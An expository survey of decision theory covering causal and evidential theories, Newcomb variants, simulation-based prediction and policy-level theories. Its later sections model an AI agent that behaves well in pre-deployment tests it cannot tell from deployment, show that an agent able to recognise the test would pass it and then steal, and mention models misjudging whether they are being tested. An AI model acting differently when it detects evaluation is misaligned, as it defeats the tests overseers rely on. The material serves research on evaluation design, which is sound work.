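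Spohn simplifies his diagram by removing the decision, which is a common cause of the act and the prediction. He draws an arrow from the act to the prediction to record that connection. He can then apply the ordinary expected-utility rule to the act and still recommend one-boxing.

The obvious objection to Spohn's account is that the agent in Newcomb's problem starts deliberating only after the prediction. Spohn answers that the agent may have been committed to one-boxing all along, just as you believed, before anyone asked, that there are no polar bears in Africa. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

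It does seem weak. Decisions often show in people's faces before they act, so the extra arrow is well motivated when the decision comes before the prediction. But ordinary CDT already favours committing to one-boxing before the prediction. If the predictor relied on something that came before any commitment, Eells's diagram would fit better, and an agent who can still reconsider in front of the boxes gains $1,000 by taking both. The argument also doesn't carry over easily to the prisoner's dilemma against a twin, since your decision doesn't cause your twin's. Functional decision theory, which Levinstein and Soares defend in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), covers the twin case by positing a non-causal dependence between the two decisions.

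Roland Poellinger replied to Spohn in 2013 with another way to reach one-boxing. He keeps the causal arrows unchanged and adds a non-causal link between the act and the prediction, which represents the agent's knowledge that they match. His approach avoids the unnoticed lifelong commitment. However, a two-boxer already accepts that the act and the prediction match but denies that this knowledge should guide the choice, so Poellinger still has to show why it should.

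### Bets on the past and the laws of nature

Arif Ahmed's cases put pressure on CDT's line from another direction. They concern determinism, the view that the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at one time allow only one future. In the version that Kment gives in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, you are certain that determinism is true, and you must either raise your arm or keep it down. Each choice is a bet on this proposition:

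*P*: the state of the universe yesterday, together with the actual laws, guarantees that you will keep your arm down.

| | *P* is true | *P* is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | +$10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | +$1 | −$10 |

You can't affect the past or the laws of nature, so CDT uses the same probability *p* for *P* whatever you do. In dollars, raising your arm is worth 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1, and keeping it down is worth *p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10, so CDT recommends raising it, by a margin of $9. But if you raise your arm, *P* is false and you are certain to lose $1, while if you keep it down, *P* is true and you are certain to win $1.

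A committed two-boxer may not be persuaded, because adding $10 to every payoff turns the table into Newcomb's problem with $11 in the opaque box, $9 in the transparent one and a perfect predictor. But this version makes it clearer than the usual story does that CDT gives weight to an outcome you know can't happen. An ordinary predictor might be wrong this time, whereas here you are certain that the laws rule out raising your arm and winning $10.

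Ahmed's other case has no exotic payoffs. You are confident that a deterministic set of laws, L, is true, and you want to say something true by either asserting or denying L. Asserting it seems right, but CDT rates denying it at least as highly if we read "if I were to do this" as Lewis recommended, keeping the past the same and allowing a small violation of the laws just before the act. Suppose that asserting L would be speaking truly. Then L and the actual past together determine that you assert it. If you denied L after the same past, L would be false, so your denial would be true. Denying L would therefore be true whenever asserting it would be.

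A causalist can instead keep the laws fixed and let the past vary, which gives the sensible answer in both cases. In response, Kment rewords the arm bet to be about whether the *laws* would turn yesterday's actual state into a lowered arm. CDT then has to hold that proposition fixed, and it again recommends the losing bet.

Joyce defends CDT by arguing that if determinism is true, you don't really have a choice, so you should consider only what would be best if it is false. Kment's counterexample is a bet on determinism. Betting that it is true pays $1,000,000 if you are right and nothing if you are wrong. Betting that it is false pays $1 if you are right and loses $1,000,000 if you are wrong. You think determinism is very probably true, but on Joyce's reasoning you should apparently bet against it.

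*Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020) proposes ignoring any outcome that you are certain the act could produce only by breaking the laws of nature. This rule settles the arm bet, but it looks tailored to that case, because Kment shows that it fails when the bet also depends on a coin toss. Suppose someone tossed a coin yesterday that had a 60% chance of landing tails. Raising your arm now wins $1 if *P* is true *or* the coin landed heads, and keeping it down wins $1 if *P* is true *and* the coin landed tails. People who raise their arms win 40% of the time, and people who keep them down win 60% of the time. But if the coin landed heads, you can raise your arm and win without breaking any law, so the rule no longer excludes that outcome, and it recommends raising your arm.

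### Fusco's reply for CDT

Adam Elga turned Ahmed's cases into a dilemma, which Fusco sets out and answers in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2023). It has two problems, and in both you are very confident of a deterministic theory D. In the first, raising your hand wins a prize if D is true, and keeping it down wins the same prize if D is false. It seems you should raise it. The second is a Newcomb problem. Whatever you do, you get $1 million if the universe began in a way that, under D, leads to your raising your hand. Keeping your hand down adds $1,000. Under CDT, you should keep it down.

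Elga proves that the same probabilities can't justify both choices for all sizes of prize:

1. Suppose you raise your hand. If D is true, H must be true too, so H is at least as probable as D.
2. Suppose you keep it down. If D is true, H must be false, so H is no more probable than D's being false.
3. Raising your hand is the better bet on D only if D's truth is more probable in step 1 than its falsity is in step 2.
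4. H is therefore more probable on the supposition that you raise your hand. If the prize for H is large enough, you should raise it in the Newcomb problem too.

Fusco accepts the proof but denies that it refutes CDT, because an agent can start both problems with the same credences and end with different ones. As in the causal theories that use deliberation, the agent's confidence in each act and its beliefs about the prediction change as it considers the prizes.

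She illustrates this with someone who lives in Hoboken and could take a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken after predicting that the person would stay, or $15 in Secaucus after predicting that they would go. If they begin 75% confident that they will stay, the expected payoff is $7.50 for staying and $3.75 for going, so on Skyrms's model they become surer of staying. In a separate Newcomb problem, a second predictor has paid them $20 if the prediction was that they would stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus regardless. They then become surer of going. Both choices are consistent with the same starting credences.

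If Elga insists that you face his two problems at the same moment, the prizes add up and the result is a third problem. In that problem, keeping your hand down is certain to be better only if the $1,000 is worth more than the prize for the bet on D, so CDT does not require it in every case.

This is a good answer to Elga's dilemma as stated, and it relies on a feature of CDT that causalists had already developed for Death in Damascus. It doesn't help with Ahmed's arm bet, where raising your arm looks $9 better at every stage of deliberation. It also leaves a puzzle about what CDT holds fixed. You can't affect D or H, so CDT should give each the same probability whichever act you suppose. But by steps 1 and 2, H would then be at least as probable as D and no more probable than D's falsity, which is impossible if you are more than 50% confident in D. Fusco thinks we can work out what to do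 without deciding whether the past or the laws would have been different.

### Kment's unaffected facts

Kment wants to hold both the past and the laws fixed. He thinks an agent should accept every fact that their decision doesn't causally affect, because considering how an act would turn out if those facts were different is wishful thinking. But some acts may be incompatible with those facts, so he evaluates each act on the assumption that it is compatible with them. Write ◇A for that assumption. If the states are matters the decision doesn't affect, then

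value of A = P(S₁ | ◇A) × u(A, S₁) + P(S₂ | ◇A) × u(A, S₂) + …

If you are certain that the unaffected facts determine your choice, A is possible only if you do it. ◇A is then equivalent to A, and the formula becomes EDT's. If you are certain that those facts leave the choice open, ◇A adds no information and the formula becomes CDT's. If you are unsure, the value is a weighted average of the two.

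In a diagram, Kment's theory adds arrows from the past and the laws to the act, and how the act is evaluated depends on how strongly the agent believes in those arrows. In the arm bet, the arrows fully determine the evaluation, so raising your arm is worth −$1 and keeping it down is worth +$1.

His verdict on Newcomb's problem depends on the agent's view of determinism. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the box is full. An agent who is certain of determinism values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000. An agent who is certain that its choice is open values them at $500,000 and $501,000.

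Critics object to the sudden change between these cases. On this view, you should take both boxes if the past gives you a 99.99% chance of doing what you do, but only one if it leaves you no alternative. Kment replies that the values jump because the relevant probabilities jump, and that we have separate reasons for using those probabilities. This explains the jump, but people who find the jump absurd may conclude that we shouldn't use those probabilities.

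Even a small credence in determinism also has a large effect. Let *d* be that credence, and suppose the agent considers itself equally likely to make either choice. Determinism then gets a weight of *d*/(2 − *d*) in the average, and one-boxing is better once *d* exceeds about 0.2%. On Kment's theory, most people should therefore take one box, because few can be 99.8% sure that the past leaves their choices open.

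Kment has a better independent reason for his line than Spohn has. He argues that you should defer to a version of yourself who knows all the unaffected facts, which is close to the two-boxer's own argument about a friend who can see into the box. But the theory has a strange consequence in another bet on L, which Kment himself describes. A random process with known odds has settled which of the following is true, and again you want to say something true. Imagine 1,000 people in this position:

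| | Assert L | Deny L |
|---|---|---|
| L is true and guarantees denial (60%) | 0 | 600, all wrong |
| L is true and guarantees assertion (10%) | 100, all right | 0 |
| L is false and the choice is open (30%) | about 43, all wrong | about 257, all right |

About 70% of the people who assert L are right, compared with 30% of those who deny it. Yet Kment's theory recommends denying it. When the theory evaluates asserting L, it excludes the first row, which leaves 10% right and 30% wrong, or a one-in-four chance of being right. For denying L, it excludes the second row, which leaves 30% right and 60% wrong, or a one-in-three chance.

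Kment finds this plausible on reflection. He says that anyone who rejects EDT in Newcomb's problem should also ignore what their choice indicates about the relative odds of the remaining rows. That is consistent, but Kment used people's reactions to Ahmed's bets as evidence against CDT, and many people will react similarly to this one.

### Hedden's counterfactuals

Hedden (2023), in *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, argues that we should evaluate an act by the outcomes that would probably occur if we did it, whether or not the act would cause them. He regards this as a rival to CDT because an act can cause a good outcome that would have happened anyway, and an outcome can depend counterfactually on an act that doesn't cause it. For example, an act may be part of a good outcome without causing it. Under determinism, the past or the laws would also have been different if we had acted differently,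 although our acts can't cause either to change.

One of Kment's examples shows the appeal of the first point. You and Mary each have a button, and the world will improve tomorrow if either of you presses today. You are certain that Mary will press hers after your chance has passed. If you press, you cause the improvement, but it will happen either way and you don't care who causes it, so you have no reason to press.

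In a diagram for Hedden's theory, an arrow from an act to an outcome means that the outcome would be different if the act were different. On the usual reading, the contents of the opaque box in Newcomb's problem would be the same whatever you chose. The diagram therefore has the same arrows as CDT's, and Hedden's theory also recommends taking both boxes.

Counterfactual decision theory may be the same theory as CDT. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow argues that Hedden's preferred formula is the one that Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper proposed, and that all the founders of CDT endorsed counterfactual versions. They disagreed mainly about how far there are facts about what would happen. Suppose someone charges you $100 for a $1 bet on a coin toss. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, every claim of the form "if I bet, I would lose this much"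 has probability zero, so the original formula values the bet at 0, the same as refusing it. Lewis avoided this problem by using the chances that the act would produce.

If Gallow is right, Mary's button refutes only a literal reading of the slogan that you should choose the act with the best effects. Hedden has a good reason to prefer counterfactuals to that slogan, but counterfactuals don't settle which facts to hold fixed. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, imagines someone on a roof with no safety net below. It seems true that they would die if they jumped, and also that, since they don't want to die, they would jump only if there were a net. Each claim depends on holding different facts fixed, so a decision theory has to specify which ones to use.

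Fusco raises a further problem in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*. Once an agent has acted, "if I did this, the box would be full" is true exactly when the box is full. An agent that updates on having just taken one box is therefore 99% confident in that conditional, the same probability EDT used from the start. So a counterfactual theorist has to explain why an agent should choose using credences that it will give up as soon as it acts.

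### Sjölander's personal decision theory

Sjölander's complaint about CDT is that it uses averages. As Sjölander defines CDT, the agent asks what would happen on average if everyone in the population did a certain act. But an act can help most people and harm others. *Personal decision theory*, which Sjölander proposed in June 2026, tells the agent to choose the act *a* with the highest value of

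E(U(*a*, ε) | ε; *m*).

Here ε stands for all the background factors that make this particular agent who they are, U(*a*, ε) is the utility this agent would get from doing *a*, and *m* is the agent's model of the world. The rule therefore holds everything about the individual fixed.

Suppose smoking is good for 60% of people and bad for the rest, and each person gets utility 1 from the act that suits them and 0 from the other. If everyone followed CDT in Sjölander's sense, they would all smoke and average 0.6. If everyone followed personal decision theory with a correct model, each would do what suited them and the average would be 1.

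Sjölander's proof that this rule does best across a population assumes, as in the comparison of CDT with EDT, that theories affect utility only through acts and that the agents' models are correct. The second assumption is very strong. In Sjölander's framework, an agent's act and background factors completely determine the outcome, so agents with correct models know exactly what each act would bring and, unsurprisingly, do best.

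The rule has a sensible basis, since people care about what will happen to them, not to the average person. But most causalists already tell agents to use everything they know about themselves, and Sjölander suspects that some writers meant CDT this way all along.

In Sjölander's diagram of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's decision theory to both the act and the prediction, but none runs from the act to the prediction. Taking the second box adds its contents to any agent's winnings, so personal decision theory recommends taking both. The proof that personal decision theory is the best theory does not apply here, because the agent's theory also affects the prediction. Assuming a correct model also changes the problem, because an agent that knew exactly what it would get from each act would already know whether the opaque box was full, and EDT would then also recommend taking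 both.

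## Agents that may themselves be the predictor's simulation

Lewis's ideal predictor would run a replica of the agent through Newcomb's problem. A good enough replica would also think it was the real agent. An agent who knows how the predictor works can't be sure of being the original, and that uncertainty may lead even an ordinary CDT agent to take one box.

The argument goes back at least to a 2005 blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, works it out in detail. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated, and wants the real agent to end up with as much money as possible. If it is real, the predictor has already filled the boxes, and the choice affects only the extra $1,000. If it is simulated, its choice causes the predictor to put in the million or leave it out. These are the payoffs to the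 real agent:

| | Agent is real, box full | Agent is real, box empty | Agent is simulated, real agent takes one box | Agent is simulated, real agent takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing no longer dominates. If the agent is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent, one-boxing causes an expected gain of ½ × $1,000,000 = $500,000 and two-boxing causes an expected gain of ½ × $1,000 = $500, so CDT recommends one-boxing. One-boxing is better whenever the chance of being the simulation is more than 1 in 1,001.

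EDT also recommends taking one box, by a margin of $999,000 multiplied by the predictor's accuracy. This equals CDT's margin if the predictor is right only half the time. EDT's margin grows with accuracy because EDT also treats this copy's choice as evidence that the other copy has probably taken one box, while CDT counts only what this copy's choice causes.

The argument works even with transparent boxes if the predictor simulates the agent seeing the million. An agent that sees the million may then be the simulation, so under CDT it should leave the $1,000.

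### Prediction from ordinary statistics

Neal doesn't think one-boxing is right in general, because a predictor doesn't have to simulate anyone to be accurate enough that EDT and CDT recommend different choices. It needs an accuracy of just over 50.05%. Neal argues that a rich and unscrupulous experimenter could achieve this today by grouping people by facts such as height, birthplace and whether they have taken a philosophy course, then predicting that each person will choose as their group usually does.

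In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. A predictor that guesses the more common choice in each group would be right for 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. It can equalise these rates by randomising. If it predicts one-boxing for everyone in the small group and for a random 13.9% of the large one, it is right about 77% of the time for both one-boxers and two-boxers.

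The experimenter can't find the group figures by asking people what they would do, since many would act differently with real money in front of them. Neal proposes deceiving an initial set of participants, for instance by bribing others to vouch for the predictor. The experimenter records what these participants choose and adjusts the claimed accuracy until it matches what the records make possible, so that later participants hear a true claim. Some evidence suggests the method would work. When Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky looked back at 40 people's answers in a 1992 experiment, a simple rule correctly sorted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers, although Neal warns that they chose the rule after seeing the answers.

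The set-up fails if participants know their own group and how the predictor treats it. They then learn nothing more about the box from choosing, so EDT would also recommend taking both boxes.

Neal thinks it is rational to take both boxes from a predictor of this kind. In one example, a predictor achieves 80% accuracy in a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, reading and diet. It perhaps uses church records or bowling scores. The participants don't know which differences explain its success, but taking both boxes pays $1,000 more under every possible explanation. Neal concludes that not knowing the explanation shouldn't change their choice.

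A simpler case supports this. The predictor fills every opaque box if most people would take one box, and otherwise leaves them all empty. Participants know that 80% of the population would make the same choice, but not which one. A typical person who takes one box should be 80% confident that most others would too, so EDT values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. But everyone finds the same amount in the opaque box, so two-boxers always get $1,000 more than one-boxers.

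The wealth argument therefore fails within any one population, though a one-boxer can make it again by comparing several. Take two towns of 100 people, one with 80 one-boxers and the other with 20. Across both towns, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. Neal, discussing a similar version of the prisoner's dilemma, answers that people can't choose which group they belong to. This is the usual two-boxer reply, and a committed one-boxer may still reject it. But the example makes it easier to see how one-boxers could be rich even if one-boxing wasn't a good idea.

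Neal also gives an election example that is awkward for EDT. A voter who supports the liberal candidate is tolerant, which tends to make people liberal, and conscientious, which tends to make them conservative. Her voting would be evidence that other conscientious people will vote too, and most of them support her opponent, so under EDT she should stay at home.

### Near-perfect prediction

Statistics about groups won't make a predictor right 99.99% of the time, because a person's choice might depend on whether a certain memory happens to surface or a pencil breaks during a calculation. Neal concludes that near-perfect prediction requires a detailed simulation of the person's thoughts and surroundings. Such a simulation is far beyond current technology, and quantum mechanics rules out a perfect copy of a person. Nobody knows whether a coarser copy would be accurate enough.

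On Neal's view, CDT recommends taking both boxes when the predictor is fairly good and taking only one when it is nearly perfect. If that is right, the strong appeal of one-boxing against a nearly perfect predictor is no evidence for EDT, because CDT recommends it too.

This reasoning is about human participants. Software can be easier to predict, because a predictor that reads a program's code and finds an instruction to take one box doesn't need to run the program. The program then has no reason to suspect that it is a simulation, so CDT again recommends taking both boxes, however accurate the predictor is.

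The number of simulations matters too. A predictor with unreliable simulations might run three and go with the majority. Neal supposes that every copy, including the real agent, takes one box with probability *p*. The agent has a ¼ chance of being real, in which case one-boxing loses $1,000. It has a ¾ chance of being a simulation, but its choice then matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). One-boxing is therefore better than two-boxing by

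¾ × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 − ¼ × $1,000.

This is zero when *p* is about 99.983%, which would also earn the real agent the most on average. Randomising with that probability earns an average of eight cents more than always taking one box. Neal's point is that randomising helps at all, which it couldn't if the real and simulated agents had to make the same choice.

The formula also creates a problem for CDT. If the agent is sure that its copies will take both boxes, *p* is zero and two-boxing is better by $250, so agents with this expectation all take both boxes and get $1,000. A little doubt prevents this, since one-boxing is better for any *p* between 0.017% and 99.983%. But if the agent is a deterministic program, the other two simulations always agree, so no single simulation can change the majority, and CDT recommends both boxes. A predictor should therefore expect such a CDT agent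 to take one box if it runs the program once, but both if it runs the program three times as a precaution. An EDT agent takes one box in either case. It is hard to see why a redundant check should reverse the rational choice, and this seriously weakens the claim that CDT needs no replacement when the predictor uses simulation.

### What the argument assumes

Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not what it is made of. On this view, a detailed simulation of a person is conscious. If such simulations weren't conscious, people could tell from their own experience that they were real, and Neal thinks they should then take both boxes.

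Consciousness matters much less for software. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) assumes only that an AI agent can act, that running a copy of its computation simulates it faithfully, and that the agent can't tell a good simulation from reality. A program that always assumed it was real would then be wrong whenever someone simulated it, whether or not it was conscious.

Neal notes that an AI on an ordinary digital computer would be easy to copy exactly and run in advance, but doesn't claim that the right choice is the same for an AI as for a human. One difficulty is that it's unclear whether two identical runs contain two conscious beings or one. This hardly affects the calculation in Newcomb's problem, because even a 0.1% chance of being the simulation is roughly enough to justify one-boxing.

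The argument also works only if the simulation cares about the real agent. A simulation that cares only about itself has nothing to gain from either choice, since the predictor will presumably switch it off. An agent following CDT then considers only the possibility that it is real, and takes both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre and perhaps incoherent, because people change from minute to minute, and someone who doesn't care about a near-identical person may have no reason to care about their own future self. That inference seems hasty, because people can care about their own future without caring as much about a duplicate's. But the simulation doesn't have to care very much. An agent that thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated should take one box if it would value a dollar for the real agent at more than 0.1% of a dollar for itself.

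Whether an AI agent has the same goal inside a simulation as outside it depends on how the designer specifies the goal. A program designed to raise the balance of a particular bank account has the same goal in both cases, but one designed to get a high reward for its current run does not.

The same assumption explains why self-locating uncertainty doesn't solve the prisoner's dilemma against a twin. An agent may not know which twin it is, but if each twin wants money only for itself, defecting earns $1,000 more for whichever one it is. So CDT still recommends defecting, and Neal defends that answer.

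Finally, the agent must be unable to tell which copy it is. An agent that could recognise the simulation would take one box there and both in reality, collecting $1,001,000. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, software in some of the company's diesel cars similarly detected when they were being tested. Current AI models can misjudge whether they are in a test. In incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, testers had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, and the models discounted evidence that they had reached real systems. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports that several properties that let overseers monitor AI systems are weakening, which may also make it harder to find out whether a model suspects a test.

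### An AI agent that faces a test before deployment

A developer who tests an AI agent in a simulated environment is in much the same position as Newcomb's predictor. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that manages a user's money. The agent gets utility 1 from investing the money and 3 from stealing it. The user first runs the agent once in simulation, and the agent can't distinguish this test from deployment. If it steals in the test, the user never gives it the real money and it gets 0.

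Because the agent can't tell the two situations apart, it must steal with the same probability *p* in both. Its expected utility is

(1 − *p*)² × 1 + (1 − *p*)*p* × 3 = 1 + *p* − 2*p*².

| Probability of stealing each time | Chance of passing the test | Chance of stealing the real money | Agent's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| ¼ | 75% | 18.75% | 1.125 |
| ½ | 50% | 25% | 1 |
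| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The agent's best plan is to steal a quarter of the time, so the test doesn't make it honest. But an agent that could recognise the test would behave well during it and then steal every time.

Game theorists model this as *imperfect recall*, where an agent lacks information it once had. They group the situations an agent can't tell apart into an *information set*. An agent that can pass through the same information set twice is *absentminded*, since it acts without knowing whether it has been there before. The simulated and real runs belong to different copies of the program, but the mathematics is the same as for a single absentminded agent.

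Tewolde and colleagues also show how to model the asset manager as a team of two players, one in the test and one in deployment. The model must assign the roles secretly at random and make both players use the same strategy. If the players knew their roles, the first would invest and the second would steal, for a utility of 3. If they didn't know their roles but could use different strategies, one would always invest and the other always steal. They would succeed half the time, for an average utility of 1.5, which is still more than 1.125.

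Forgetting can even benefit the agent. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde et al., 2024) gives the example of a customer who considers giving money to an investment bot after a free trial. A bot that knows when the trial has ended will behave well during it and then steal the money, so the customer walks away. But if the bot can't tell whether the trial has ended, it has a reason to behave well throughout, so the customer can trust it and both end up better off.

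### Causal and evidential equilibria

A plan is a *CDT equilibrium* if the agent can't gain by departing from it once, assuming it follows the plan at all other times. The plan is an *EDT equilibrium* if the agent can't gain by departing from it in the same way every time the agent is in a given information set.

The asset manager's best plan, which is to steal a quarter of the time, is consistent with causal decision theory. An agent following this plan faces 75 deployments for every 100 tests, so it should assign a probability of 4/7 to being in the test and 3/7 to being in deployment. If it invests in the test, it can expect 1.5 from deployment, because there it will invest three quarters of the time and steal one quarter of the time.

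- Stealing now: 4/7 × 0 + 3/7 × 3 = 9/7
- Investing now: 4/7 × 1.5 + 3/7 × 1 = 9/7

Neither act is better, so the agent has no reason to depart from the plan. An EDT agent compares the values in the last column of the table and also chooses a quarter. Both theories therefore have the same single equilibrium in this example, although the reasoning differs.

CDT and EDT have different equilibria if the user runs the test twice. The agent's expected utility is now (1 − *p*)²(1 + 2*p*), which is highest when it never steals, so never stealing is the only EDT equilibrium. Always stealing is also a CDT equilibrium, although it earns nothing. An agent that expects to steal every time sees no benefit in investing once, because it would steal in the second test and the user would catch it. Even slight doubt about its later behaviour would give it a reason to stop always stealing. In Newcomb's problem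 with three simulations, the corresponding bad equilibrium, in which every copy takes both boxes, can persist despite a very small amount of doubt.

According to Berker and colleagues, the best plan is always an EDT equilibrium and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium, but the reverse of each claim can fail. A CDT agent can therefore follow the best plan, but CDT doesn't guarantee that it will. Without absentmindedness, CDT and EDT equilibria are the same.

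A designer may still prefer to look for CDT equilibria, because finding the best plan can take an impractical amount of computation. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) shows that CDT equilibria are in general easier to find than EDT equilibria, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests several methods of finding CDT equilibria on 61 problems. In the simulated-testing problems that a general-purpose solver could solve completely, these methods found the best plan. In three randomly generated problems, the solver found plans worth about 5 or 6% more than those the best of these methods typically found. The paper also gives an example in which the methods settle on a plan arbitrarily worse than the best one.

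CDT's success here also depends on how the agent assigns probabilities to being in the test. The figure of 4/7 comes from counting every test and every deployment equally. A rival approach assigns a probability to each way the whole episode could go, then divides that probability equally among the runs the episode contains. An agent that steals a quarter of the time fails the test in a quarter of episodes and goes through both runs in the rest, so it gives a probability of ¼ + ⅜ = ⅝ to being in the test. Investing is then worth about 1.31 and stealing 1.125, so an agent following CDT would abandon the best plan. It would settle on stealing about 18.6% of the time, which is worth slightly less.

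In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether CDT would recommend the plan that looked best in advance if the agent had suitable beliefs about which observer it is (its "anthropics"). If the predictor runs copies of the agent, counting the runs gives the agent an independent reason for such beliefs. If the predictor only reads code or consults statistics, the agent would have to suspect that it was a simulation even though none was being run, and its main reason for doing so would be that CDT then gives better advice.

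## Theories that choose a plan or disposition instead of an act

A CDT agent that thinks it may be a simulation sometimes follows the plan that looked best in advance. Under several other theories, the agent follows such a plan whether or not anyone is simulating it. These theories differ most from CDT and EDT when the agent sees the result of a prediction before acting. EDT usually agrees with CDT then, because the agent's choice gives no further evidence about the prediction.

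### Parfit's hitchhiker

The simplest example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller is stranded in a desert without money. A driver offers him a lift to town in return for $1,000 from a cash machine there. She can't make him pay once they arrive, and she will take him only if she predicts that he will pay. Suppose that he cares only about himself, that dying would be as bad for him as losing $1 million, and that her predictions are right 99% of the time.

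| | Expected result before the driver decides | Result once in town |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller who would pay | −$10,990 | −$1,000 |
| Traveller who would refuse | −$990,000 | $0 |

In town, CDT recommends refusing because paying can't affect a rescue that has already happened. EDT also recommends refusing, because the traveller already knows he is safe and paying would give him no further evidence of it. The driver foresees this and usually leaves followers of both theories in the desert. Even if she were much less accurate, being willing to pay would be better in advance, as long as she was right more than about 50.03% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their own proposal, functional decision theory (FDT), gets more utility than either standard theory in this problem.

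A CDT or EDT traveller would gladly bind himself in advance, for instance by signing a contract that costs $2,000 to break. He dies because he has no way to do that in the desert.

### Transparent boxes

The transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which followers of CDT and EDT both usually end up poor, comes from Gibbard and Harper. Suppose the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing the million, and puts it in the box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000. If she is right 99% of the time, these are the average payoffs of the four possible policies:

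| If the million is there | If it is missing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one box | Take one box | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | $10,010 |

CDT and EDT both recommend the third policy. The best policy takes the extra $1,000 only when the million is missing.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, asks whether such losses show a flaw in the theories or only the agent's inability to bind itself. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had defended standard decision theory by attributing the losses to the inability to bind. Meacham points out that this defence would help EDT more than CDT. An EDT agent that can bind itself before it sees the boxes will commit to taking one. A CDT agent will do the same only if the predictor hasn't yet made her forecast. If she made it before the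 agent was born, binding can't influence it, so the CDT agent takes both boxes. An EDT agent would still bind itself, because doing so is evidence that she predicted it would take one box.

Binding also protects EDT in a case where it does worse than CDT. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. An EDT agent always bets on the Red Sox, because if it is told it will win, it prefers winning $2 to winning $1, and if it is told it will lose, it prefers losing $1 to losing $2. It loses $7 on average over the series. A CDT agent ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and gains $7 on average. An EDT agent that could bind itself beforehand would also bet on the Yankees.

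Meacham still rejects the excuse. If a theory gives bad advice to people who can't bind themselves, the fact that it would give better advice in a different situation doesn't help them.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes someone who, unlike the rescued traveller, gets nothing for paying. A trustworthy predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000 provided it predicts that you would have handed over $100 after tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks you for $100. You had no warning of the game and will never play it again.

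Before the toss, a disposition to pay has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a disposition to refuse has an expected value of zero. Once the coin has landed tails, paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an article on the LessWrong forum's wiki, explains that CDT and EDT both recommend refusing when Omega asks, although both would recommend agreeing in advance to pay.

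Refusing is easier to sympathise with here than in the desert case. You would have received the $10,000 only if events had gone differently, and Nesov adds that you don't care about parallel worlds where they might have.

The case for paying looks stronger in a symmetrical version of the game. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid after the other result. People who would pay either way always leave with $9,900, and people who would refuse either way always leave with nothing. CDT still recommends refusing. EDT may recommend paying, because paying after heads is evidence that you would have paid after tails.

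One of Nesov's readers replied with a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega and nothing to people who would have paid. If *p* is the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, being willing to pay is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and being unwilling is worth *p* × $10,000. Paying is therefore the better policy only if *p* is below about 33%. No-mega still matters after the agent has met Omega, because an agent that chooses policies by their value before the evidence came in has to use its earlier estimate of *p*, from a time when it had no reason to expect either predictor.

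Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, makes a similar point with a case called Newcomb's Revenge. A demon puts the million in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes from the demon, but committed one-boxers leave with $1,000 and committed two-boxers with $1,001,000. Schwarz concludes that we can't say which disposition is better without knowing more about the world. People probably meet someone who is deciding whether to trust them more often than they meet someone who rewards untrustworthiness. That is a good practical reason to be trustworthy, but it depends on facts about other people.

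### Dispositions and resolutions

The philosopher David Gauthier developed the best-known early theory of this kind in the 1980s, mainly to explain why self-interested people should keep agreements. He compared a *straightforward maximiser*, who defects in every prisoner's dilemma, with a *constrained maximiser*, who cooperates with anyone they expect to cooperate. Gauthier argued that constrained maximisers do better if people can read each other's dispositions well enough.

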